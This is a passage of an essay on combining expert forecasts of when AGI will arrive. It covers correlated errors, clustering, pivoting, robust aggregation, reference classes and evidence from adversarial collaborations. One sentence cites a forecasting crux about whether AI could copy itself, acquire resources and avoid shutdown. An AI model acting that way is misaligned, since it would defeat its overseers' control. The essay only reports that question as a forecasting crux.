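Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". The value of k never exceeds 1/r, however large the group is.

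| Correlation of errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 390 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 390 | 2,778 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.2, 2,778 people, as many as answered the 2023 survey, are worth about 5 independent experts. The first ten of them are already worth 3.6. (The same expression limits the extremizing factor in the partial-information model.)

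r can't be estimated from the answers to a single question, because a shared error moves them all by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. If r is 0.2, a standard error calculated in the usual way from the spread of 2,778 answers is about 26 times too small. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, describes a similar problem in committees. Averaging the judgments of twelve evaluators whose biases are correlated at 0.9 cuts random noise to 0.29 of one member's. But it removes only about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the committee is almost as biased as any one member.

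The formula assumes that all the experts are equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that nobody can tell in advance which way the errors lean. Clemen and Winkler focused on normally distributed errors, which they thought were often a reasonable approximation, though survey answers of "never" don't fit a normal distribution. The correlation r is between the experts' errors, and it can be much lower than the correlation between their forecasts. For example, two excellent weather forecasters agree nearly every day because both are right, but their errors may be unrelated.

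If all the assumptions hold, equal weights are still best whatever the value of r. Correlation is a reason to be less confident in the average, but it doesn't change the average itself. It affects the pooled date only when some experts are more alike than others.

### Where correlation comes from

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) studies AI agents as forecasters, but its algebra applies to people too. Each forecaster gives a weight ρ to public documents, which everyone has, and 1 − ρ to private ones. The errors in the two kinds of documents are independent, with variances σ²pub and σ²priv, so the correlation between two forecasters' errors is

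r = ρ²σ²pub / [ρ²σ²pub + (1 − ρ)²σ²priv].

If public and private material are equally error-prone, a weight of one third on public documents gives a correlation of 0.2 between forecasters. A weight of one half gives 0.5, and three quarters gives 0.9. The paper also allows the private errors to be correlated, as they might be when the agents run on the same underlying model. If the private errors have a correlation of 0.5, a weight of one third on public documents gives a correlation of 0.6 between forecasters instead of 0.2. People with the same training might also misread different documents in the same way.

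Consulting experts who use different evidence may not help much if that evidence is correlated. Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues plus some noise, and conclude that the correlation between cues is central to how correlated experts' opinions are. Suppose one forecaster looks only at benchmark scores and another only at spending on computing. If the two series have a correlation of 0.8 and neither forecaster adds noise, their opinions also have a correlation of 0.8, even though they share no data.

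Correlations between experts in other fields are often high. Broomell and Budescu cite figures of 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages from the same five facts, the average correlation was 0.60. Some of this agreement may reflect accurate forecasts, so not all of these figures are safe to use as r in the formula.

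### What is known about AI forecasters

Nobody can measure how strongly experts' errors about the date of AGI are correlated until AGI arrives. The best available substitute is probably the 2023 survey's random assignment of question formats. The format alone doubled the pooled estimate of the wait for high-level machine intelligence, so at least one format pushed its respondents' forecasts in the same direction.

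This allows a rough estimate of r. Suppose the truth lies midway between the two formats' answers on a logarithmic scale. Each group is then off by a factor of √2, so the shared error has a variance of (ln √2)², or 0.12. Individual answers ran from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 at the 85th. If the logarithms of the waits are normally distributed, their variance is about 0.90. The correlation is then 0.12/(0.12 + 0.90), or about 0.12, so the roughly 860 people who answered either version are worth about eight independent experts. If the truth is not midway, the shared error is larger on average. The estimate also counts only the shared error that comes from the format, so the real correlation is probably higher.

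Forecasts whose dates have passed offer a little more evidence. Todd found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated recent progress. But one can't calculate a correlation from a single episode.

Experts' dates also tend to move together. The survey's pooled dates became much earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In late 2026, a single METR report was the biggest influence on how Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts. These shifts are good evidence that experts share sources but weak evidence that they share errors, since independent thinkers should also react to important news.

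Forecasters can also influence each other. Suppose A expects AGI in 10 years, and B would say 50 but sees A's forecast and settles on 30. The average of 10 and 30 is 20, which gives A's original opinion three times the weight of B's. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models networks of experts who adjust their forecasts in this way. Giberson's *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* summarizes an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which seeing other people's estimates made the estimates more alike without making their average more accurate.

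On public forecasting sites, later forecasters can often see the crowd's date before entering their own. How much this affects the 1,900 forecasts of general AI on Metaculus is unknown. Metaculus describes an analysis of questions on many subjects, which estimated that doubling the number of forecasters would lower the Brier score by only 0.012 and concluded that ten forecasters were nearly as reliable as thirty. Correlated errors would produce this pattern, but so would questions so inherently uncertain that extra forecasters can't help.

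It is similarly uncertain how much shared communities and self-selection affect forecasts. In the survey by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, Anthropic staff and American adults gave very different answers to the same questions. The staff may know more, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join an AI company. Full-time timeline forecasters presumably also differ from researchers who never took up the subject. People who read and argue with each other probably share assumptions that none of them would list as evidence.

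### Identical forecasts with different right answers

Even a perfect estimate of r would not settle how to pool probabilities. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, A, B and C each get one card from a shuffled Jack, Queen and King, and the highest card wins. A and B look only at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that C will win. Either would have reported 0% if they had the King, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100%.

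Before anyone looked, C's chance was one third. With the same prior and the same two forecasts, the right answer changes if A and B have different information:

| What A and B know | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Both have seen only A's card | 50% |
| Each has evidence that is independent once we know whether C wins | 67% |
| Each has seen only their own card | 100% |

The linear pool, the median and the geometric pool all give 50%. Extremizing away from the prior by a factor of 2 gives 67%. No formula that uses only the two forecasts and the prior can give the right answer in all three cases.

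The card deal is unusual because the two experts' answers are more informative together than separately. This violates the diminishing-returns assumption behind Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor. AI forecasters who read mostly the same material are probably closer to the first row of the table, but their forecasts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### Counting by head and by cluster

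One practical remedy is to group experts by their main source of evidence, pool the forecasts within each group, and then pool the groups. Suppose ten forecasters all take their dates from one published model of AI progress, with a median wait of 10 years, and two others, who each rely on different evidence, have median waits of 50 and 500 years. If every forecaster counts equally, the model gets ten-twelfths of the weight. If every group counts equally, it gets one-third, which reproduces the three-forecaster example.

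| Pool | Counted by | 50% date | 80% date | By year 10 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Head | 13 years | 36 years | 43% | 91% |
| Linear | Cluster | 47 years | 375 years | 21% | 63% |
| Median | Head | 10 years | 23 years | 50% | 99.9% |
| Median | Cluster | 50 years | 116 years | 13% | 75% |
| Geometric | Head | 14 years | 31 years | 37% | 99.7% |
| Geometric | Cluster | 44 years | 80 years | 11% | 89% |

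Counting clusters of experts instead of individual experts moves the 50% date by 30 to 40 years for any of these pools. Switching pools while keeping the same way of counting moves it by at most 6 years. For the 50% date, then, deciding whether to count every signatory of a joint forecast separately matters more than choosing between the linear and geometric pools.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) supports this treatment of exact copies. In its model, fully redundant experts share the weight that one of them would have had alone. Experts in real clusters are rarely fully redundant. If the ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the outsiders' errors are independent, the cluster counts as 1.8 experts under the formula. With that weight, the linear pool gives a 50% date of 28 years, about midway between the other two answers.

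The main objection to clustering is that agreement may itself be evidence. If ten skilled people separately checked the model against its rivals and all chose it, their choice is some reason to trust it, and counting them as one vote gives them too little weight. One vote is about right if they adopted the model because a colleague did. Clustering also requires someone to decide which experts belong together, and anyone who dislikes a forecast can lower its weight by finding something its supporters have in common.

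*Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, but the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate in large ones. For example, suppose specialists' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other, while generalists' errors have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. One or two specialists then beat the same number of generalists, but three generalists beat three specialists. As the groups grow, the error variance of the average forecast approaches 0.8 for specialists and 0.2 for generalists.

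### Weights from a covariance matrix

Clustering is a crude form of a more general method. A *covariance matrix* lists the variance of every expert's error and the covariance of every pair, and from it one can calculate the weights that give the average the smallest variance. For two experts with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the first expert's weight is

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

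If two experts' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.7, the more accurate expert gets 79% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight is 92%, and at 0.9 it is 129%, which leaves the less accurate expert with −29%. If the less accurate expert's date then moved ten years later, the pooled date would move about three years earlier.

A negative weight can make sense. At a correlation of 0.9, the second expert tends to repeat the first one's errors on a larger scale, so the gap between their forecasts hints at the direction of the shared error. But when two experts are very alike, the denominator is small, and a slight error in the estimate of r changes the weights drastically. If ten experts are exact copies of one another, the matrix has no inverse, and the weights can't be calculated the usual way.

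Estimating the correlations takes a long record of settled questions, because each pair of experts has its own correlation. Twelve experts form 66 pairs, and 390 form nearly 76,000. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves a related result for probability forecasts. If the experts' evidence can be correlated in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal pooling rule grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, roughly 1/ε² cases are enough to get within ε of the best possible accuracy, however many experts there are. AGI has no past cases, so covariance weights for timelines have to use correlations estimated from other questions.

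### Asking experts to predict each other's answers

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, get information about the overlap in people's evidence without using past cases. They ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the average estimate that everyone else will give. Their method, *pivoting*, uses the difference between the two.

Suppose public information points to a wait of 40 years, while each expert also has private evidence, which points to 20 years on average. Each expert weights the two equally, so the average estimate is 30 years. An expert whose estimate is 30 expects other experts' private evidence to point to about 30, and so expects them to average that with the public 40 and answer 35. Across all the experts, the average prediction of others' answers is also 35.

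The predictions are closer to the public figure than the estimates are, because everyone knows what the public information is but has to guess at other people's private evidence. Moving the average estimate further away from the average prediction therefore reduces the influence of the public information. If f is the average estimate and g the average prediction, the *minimal pivot* is

f + (f − g) = 30 + (30 − 35) = 25 years.

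In a large group, private errors cancel, and the right answer in this example is 20 years. The minimal pivot therefore corrects half of the error. Rilling (*Neutral Pivoting*, 2024) doubles the correction, giving an estimate of f + 2(f − g), which is exactly 20 here. The ideal multiplier on (f − g) is 1/(pw), where p is the share of people with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Usually p and w are unknown, but Rilling proves that for a large crowd in this model, any multiplier from 0 to 2 does at least as well as the plain average in expected squared error.

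Rilling tested these methods on data from twelve experiments on subjects such as calories, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball and general knowledge. The doubled correction beat the plain average in all twelve, significantly in ten, and was the most accurate of the seven methods in eight. For grocery prices, it reduced the typical error from 8.90 to 7.79. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, earlier reported that the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the average.

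The result was weaker in a coin-flip experiment where everyone with extra evidence had seen the same extra flips. The doubled correction lowered the error from 9.3 to 8.5, which was not statistically significant, and Rilling's theorem doesn't cover this case. This case closely resembles the cluster of ten forecasters who share one model, so anyone who uses pivoting may still need to look for clusters.

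Pivoting also depends on people having a fair idea of what others think, but the researchers in the 2023 survey did not seem to realize how far apart their timelines were. And if a website displays the crowd's average, people can copy it when asked to predict the average. The estimates and predictions then have the same average, so pivoting makes no correction. A survey would need to collect both answers before showing anyone the results.

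### Guarantees for the worst case

*Robust aggregation* is the search for pooling rules that work acceptably even if the experts' evidence overlaps in the least helpful way. The measure of a rule is its *regret*, the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows exactly what evidence each expert has and how it is related. The worst-case regret is the largest regret that any allowed arrangement of evidence can cause.

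Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) report in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that when two experts' evidence may be correlated in any way, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.25, which can be achieved by ignoring both experts and always answering 50%. Knowing how often each expert gives each forecast doesn't improve this guarantee, because it doesn't show how much their evidence overlaps. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, a rule that combines log odds brings the worst-case regret below 0.0226, and no rule can get below about 0.0225. The independence assumption therefore reduces the worst-case regret by a factor of about 11.

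Pooling many forecasts can be unreliable even when the experts' evidence is independent. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves that as the number of identical, conditionally independent experts grows, no rule can guarantee a lower regret than always answering 50%, because small differences in the unknown prior can completely change the answer. Suppose 390 such experts all say 25%. If the prior was 26%, each expert found slight evidence against the event, and their combined evidence makes it practically impossible, whereas a prior of 24% makes it practically certain. A fully informed person knows the prior and so makes almost no error, but the person pooling the forecasts has to guess.

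More detailed knowledge of the experts can help a great deal. In an example from Tang and Zhang's *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026), three situations are equally likely and both experts are calibrated. The first expert says 30% in situations 1 and 2 and 70% in situation 3. The second says 10% in situation 1 and 60% in situations 2 and 3. Because both are calibrated, the true probability must be 10% in situation 1 and 70% in situation 3. It must be 50% in situation 2, since situations 1 and 2 average 30%. The best pool therefore matches the second expert in situation 1, the first in situation 3 and neither in situation 2. Nobody has a comparable record of what each expert on AI timelines would forecast in different circumstances.

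Asking experts additional questions is a more promising approach. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) models the quantity to forecast as the sum of several independent signals, each zero on average. Every expert sees one private signal and one shared signal. Suppose the shared signal is 4 and three experts' private signals are 1, −2 and 3, so the true total is 6. The experts forecast 5, 2 and 7. These add up to 14, which counts the shared signal three times. If we ask the first expert to predict the second's forecast, the answer is 4, because the first expert knows the shared signal and expects the second's private signal to be zero. Subtracting the two extra copies of 4 from 14 gives the true total of 6.

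Without the extra question, the improvement over the prior that any combining rule can guarantee shrinks toward zero as the number of experts grows. Frongillo and colleagues prove that in a more general version, where any subset of the experts may share a signal, one well-chosen question per expert is always enough to recover everything the group knows. With only d questions in total for n experts, even the best rule can miss a share 1 − d/n of the possible improvement, so asking half as many questions as there are experts could lose half of it.

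The questions that achieve this can be far harder than predicting an average. For some, an expert must predict what a second expert expects a third to say, and so on through the group. The error is guaranteed to become small only if each question can involve the beliefs of a number of experts well above the square root of the group's size, which is about 20 for a group of 390. The proof also assumes that all the experts know the complete prior distribution of the signals and reason perfectly from it.

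## Disputes over which past cases to compare AI with

Forecasters who have read the same papers can still disagree by centuries about when AGI will arrive if they compare it with different past cases. AGI would be a new technology, a goal that a scientific field has pursued since the 1950s, and possibly an event on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Each description places it in a different *reference class* (the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate), and these classes have different base rates.

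Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and Hans Reichenbach discussed it in 1949. A life insurer faces it when a customer both smokes and runs marathons. Smokers tend to die earlier than average and marathon runners later, and the insurer may have too few records of people who do both. A narrower class contains fewer cases, though they are more like the one being predicted, and the class of past AGIs is empty. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2040 as a personal opinion still has to decide which similarities to past cases should count.

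### One formula, several classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked what someone should have believed at the end of 2020 about when AGI would arrive, if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He kept the formula fixed and varied the class of past cases, which makes the effect of that choice easy to see.

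The starting point is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and begins by considering every value of that chance equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failures it is 1/66, and the chance of 16 more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%.

The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year.

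Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, 1/N. With the settings Davidson prefers, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of AGI within the next k years works out as

k / (N + n + k − 1).

The reference class supplies N. In the table, the 50% dates extend the formula well beyond 2100, where Davidson's own estimates stop.

| Reference class | First-year chance | AGI by 2036 | 50% date |
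|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 2133 |
| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 9% | 2183 or later |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 8% | 2213 or later |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% | 2253 |
| Ambitious goals of a scientific field, conservative | 1/300 | 4% | 2383 |
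| Ambitious goals of a scientific field, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 5083 |

Three of the six rows use the same class, ambitious scientific goals. Davidson listed 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but fields that failed are less likely to appear on such a list. The 50% date ranges from 2133 to 2383 depending on how much a forecaster corrects for this. The classes most like AGI also tend to have the worst data. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because settling a conjecture doesn't much resemble building AGI.

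The definition of a trial matters about as much. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if trials depend on researchers' working time, and 15% if they depend on computing power. The last two are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing quickly. After weighting these estimates and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

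Those figures are forecasts based on history. Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, and intended the figures as a prior to update with other evidence. They can still be used that way. With N = 300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the formula gives a 3.7% chance by 2040. Extremizing the three forecasters' geometric pool away from that prior by a factor of 1.5 raises the pool from 16% to 30%. With Laplace's N = 2, the prior is about 16%, so the pool hardly changes.

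### Brains, economic growth and electricity

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors* used comparisons with nature to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. The smallest anchor was the computation in a human brain during childhood and youth, about 10^24 operations, and the largest was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^41. Cotra weighted these and other anchors, then projected when someone could afford the required computation as chips became cheaper and algorithms improved. The median date was around 2050.

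In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. In 2023, Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks even 2043 now seems late.

Critics and defenders disagree about which part of Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast failed. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the anchors fit well with AI's progress since 2020 and with how far it still seems to be from AGI. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If Alexander is right, the reference class may still be useful with better inputs. But how far AI seems to be from AGI is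 a subjective judgment, so it only weakly supports the anchors.

Economic history gives another comparison. In 2020, David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Growth accelerated over most of that period, and the fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047, which in practice means that the model breaks down. Roodman noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. If the same series starts in 1950, it shows fairly steady growth of a few percent a year and no explosive growth. The model doesn't include AI, so it yields an AI timeline only if one assumes that AI would cause the explosive growth.

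In their 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to transform production because factories and firms had to reorganize around them. They expect AI to take decades too. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He thinks early AI has spread faster than that in nearly every way and suggests 10 years for AI.

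The AI Impacts survey asked what machines could do, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with how quickly people put machines to use, so the forecasts are about different events. A forecast of capable machines in 2035 is compatible with a forecast of widespread use in 2055. Averaging the two dates as rival forecasts of AGI would give 2045, which is too late for capability and too early for widespread use.

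### Trends in AI itself

The earliest dates come from forecasters who use AI's own recent record as the reference class. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, extrapolates three trends: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It uses them to forecast when there will be an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

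The uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the method would still give less than four years.

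*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines the three trends in a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after finding that they gave nearly the same date. Their agreement justifies some added confidence, but Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three, and all three feed into the same larger model, so their errors are probably correlated.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends to a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Those extrapolations cover only a few years of data, mostly about coding and AI research, so applying them to the work of surgeons and electricians requires a further argument.

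### Three reasons why experts disagree

The right way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. The experts may share an estimate but report it with random errors, have different evidence, or rely on rival models of the world, at most one of which is right. For each case, the table applies a suitable pooling method to the three forecasts, which have median waits of 10, 50 and 500 years.

| Why the forecasts differ | Suitable pool | 50% date | 80% date |
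|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors around a common estimate | Geometric mean of years | 63 years | 146 years |
| Different evidence, shared prior | Geometric pool, extremized around the prior | 27 to 60 years | 53 to 101 years |
| Rival models, at most one right | Linear pool | 47 years | 375 years |

(The ranges use a factor of 1.5 and priors with medians of 200 and 20 years.)

Averaging dates when forecasts are noisy, and probabilities when they come from rival models, follows the advice of Howerton and colleagues. Extremizing is meant for forecasts based on different evidence.

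Sevilla, who defended averaging log odds, turned much of this into a rule of thumb, which is to use the geometric pool by default for experts' all-things-considered views and the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, one might estimate a timeline assuming AGI will come from systems like today's language models, and another assuming it will come from emulated human brains. Each timeline's weight in the linear pool is then the probability that its assumption is right.

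A reader asked Sevilla about forecasts of extinction risk that came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude. Sevilla favored combining them with the arithmetic mean, reasoning that a high mean shows that most of the uncertainty comes from a possible fat tail, and that the priority is to rule that tail out. The reader still preferred the median.

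Another objection to the rule is that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that an expert's considered view is also a kind of model. Sevilla speculated in reply that the key question is how far people are using different information. That helps, but few experts on AI timelines fit neatly into one category. Typical experts give weight to both current trends and the slow spread of earlier technologies, but disagree about how much weight each deserves.

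Suppose one model, "trend", implies an 80% chance of AGI by 2040, and another, "slow", implies 5%. Two experts start with 50% on each model, so their prior forecast is 42.5%. Each then finds independent evidence that favors "trend" by nine to one, so each puts 90% on it and forecasts 72.5%. Together their evidence favors "trend" by 81 to 1, which raises the combined forecast to 79%. Linear and geometric pooling both give 72.5%. Extremizing away from the prior by a factor of 2 gives 90%, which is too high because neither model implies more than 80%.

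A better procedure is to first combine the experts' evidence about the models, then use the resulting weights to average the models' forecasts. This would require surveys to ask experts how much they trust each model as well as when they expect AGI. The AI Impacts survey collected only dates and probabilities, which aren't enough to choose a pooling method using Sevilla's rule.

### The same dispute over discount rates

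Economists have argued over a very similar problem. They need a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which future benefits count for less, to compare the cost of preventing climate damage now with the benefits a century from now. In a survey published in 2001, Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists for their rates. The average was about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

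Weitzman treated each answer as possibly the right one and averaged the resulting discount factors. At a constant rate r, one dollar in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. The probability that AGI has not arrived after t years has exactly the same form when the hazard rate is constant, so Weitzman was in effect using the linear pool. The lowest rates therefore dominate in the long run, as the 500-year forecaster does in a pooled timeline. Weitzman fitted a gamma distribution to the answers, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives a pooled rate of

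R(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ).

With μ = 4% and σ = 3%, the rate falls to 1.9% after 50 years and 1.2% after 100.

Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argued in 2015 that how fast the pooled rate should fall depends on why the economists disagreed. If their answers reflect different ethical views about future generations, collecting more answers doesn't remove the differences. If the answers are forecasts of a future interest rate, their errors partly cancel. The relevant uncertainty is then that of the combined forecast, which is much smaller, so the pooled rate should fall much more slowly.

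Under the formula, the pooled rate depends heavily on how correlated the errors in the answers are. If the 2,160 answers had independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/2,160 and the pooled rate would stay at practically 4% for centuries. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years would then be worth about $18,000 today, compared with $123,000 under Weitzman's method. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, the rate would fall to about 2.8% after a century.

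A long tail in a pooled AI timeline is justified if the skeptics may have the correct model and everyone else the wrong one. If the skeptics share the others' view and their answers differ because of random error, the tail is mostly an artifact.

### Reweighting models after AGI fails to arrive

Unlike noisy opinions, rival models can gain or lose weight depending on what happens. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to total 100%.

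This is also why the linear pool's hazard rate falls. After ten years without AGI, the three forecasters' equal weights become about 21%, 37% and 42%, and the pool's median is then 79 years away, up from 47 at the start.

Davidson applied this method to the years since 1956. With equal initial weights on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the failure to build AGI by 2020 changes the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. The most optimistic model loses most of its weight, but the other two change little because a long wait was already likely under both. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Someone who puts the chance much below 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

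### Milestones that came early

An early success can shift the weights much faster. Suppose each of the three forecasters expects AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in half the time it takes to reach AGI, with median waits of 5, 25 and 250 years and constant hazard rates. They then give AI a 34%, 8% and 0.8% chance of solving one within three years. If it does, counting only this event, equal weights become 79%, 19% and 2%, and the linear pool's median for AGI drops from 47 years to 13. The 10-year and 50-year forecasters would have equal weights again after about 26 years without AGI.

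AI milestones have repeatedly come earlier than researchers forecast. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and those surveyed in 2023 said 2025, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* judges that AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. Coding agents could do both by late 2026. The survey's median estimate for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was more than 20 years, but OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

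These surprises are evidence against the models the respondents used for software and mathematics. How strongly they count against a late date for AGI depends on what each respondent thought reaching those milestones would imply about AGI. Someone who expects full automation in 2150 because robots will struggle with plumbing could have correctly predicted all of these successes. The three-forecaster example avoids this difficulty only by assuming that all three forecasters place the milestone halfway to AGI.

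People combining forecasts can also easily give one event too much weight. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the two groups started with equal weight, this result alone would raise the experts' weight to 79%. But the institute found that the groups did about equally well over 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had resolved by mid-2025. A fair reweighting has to use all the relevant questions, chosen without knowing which group they favor.

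Lifland and colleagues reweighted a model of AI progress in this way in November 2026. The model simulates many possible trajectories, and they kept those that matched their estimate, based on METR's report, that AI was already making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those trajectories was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because the rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in a typical trajectory.

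Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, such a large speed-up by then had less than a 4% chance. The filtered forecast therefore relies on trajectories that were unlikely under the model. Reweighting can find the best of the available models without showing that any of them is good. Lifland and colleagues went on to look for mistakes in the model itself.

### Asking the two sides to find the cause

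The most direct way to learn why experts disagree is to bring them together and ask. In an earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Neither side materially changed the other's views.

The follow-up was an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study by people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for *cruxes*, questions that would usually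 be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of this small change came from events outside the discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public gave AI risk after GPT-4's release.

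Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Disagreements about the near future explain little of it either. One of the questions whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would reduce the expected disagreement between a typical member of each group from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

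The groups also gave similar forecasts of when AI would become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median skeptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Some skeptics expected a long tail of tasks to still need people, or thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to displace humans.

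Much of the remaining disagreement was about reference classes. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the results noted that this would be special pleading if they trusted such arguments only about AI, which the study did not test.

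If the two sides had disagreed mainly because they had different evidence, eight weeks of sharing it should have brought them closer together. It did not, so there is little reason to extremize their combined forecast, and the linear pool for rival models looks more suitable. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may resist good arguments and the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants who strongly disagreed. Noise may explain more of the disagreement among ordinary AI researchers.

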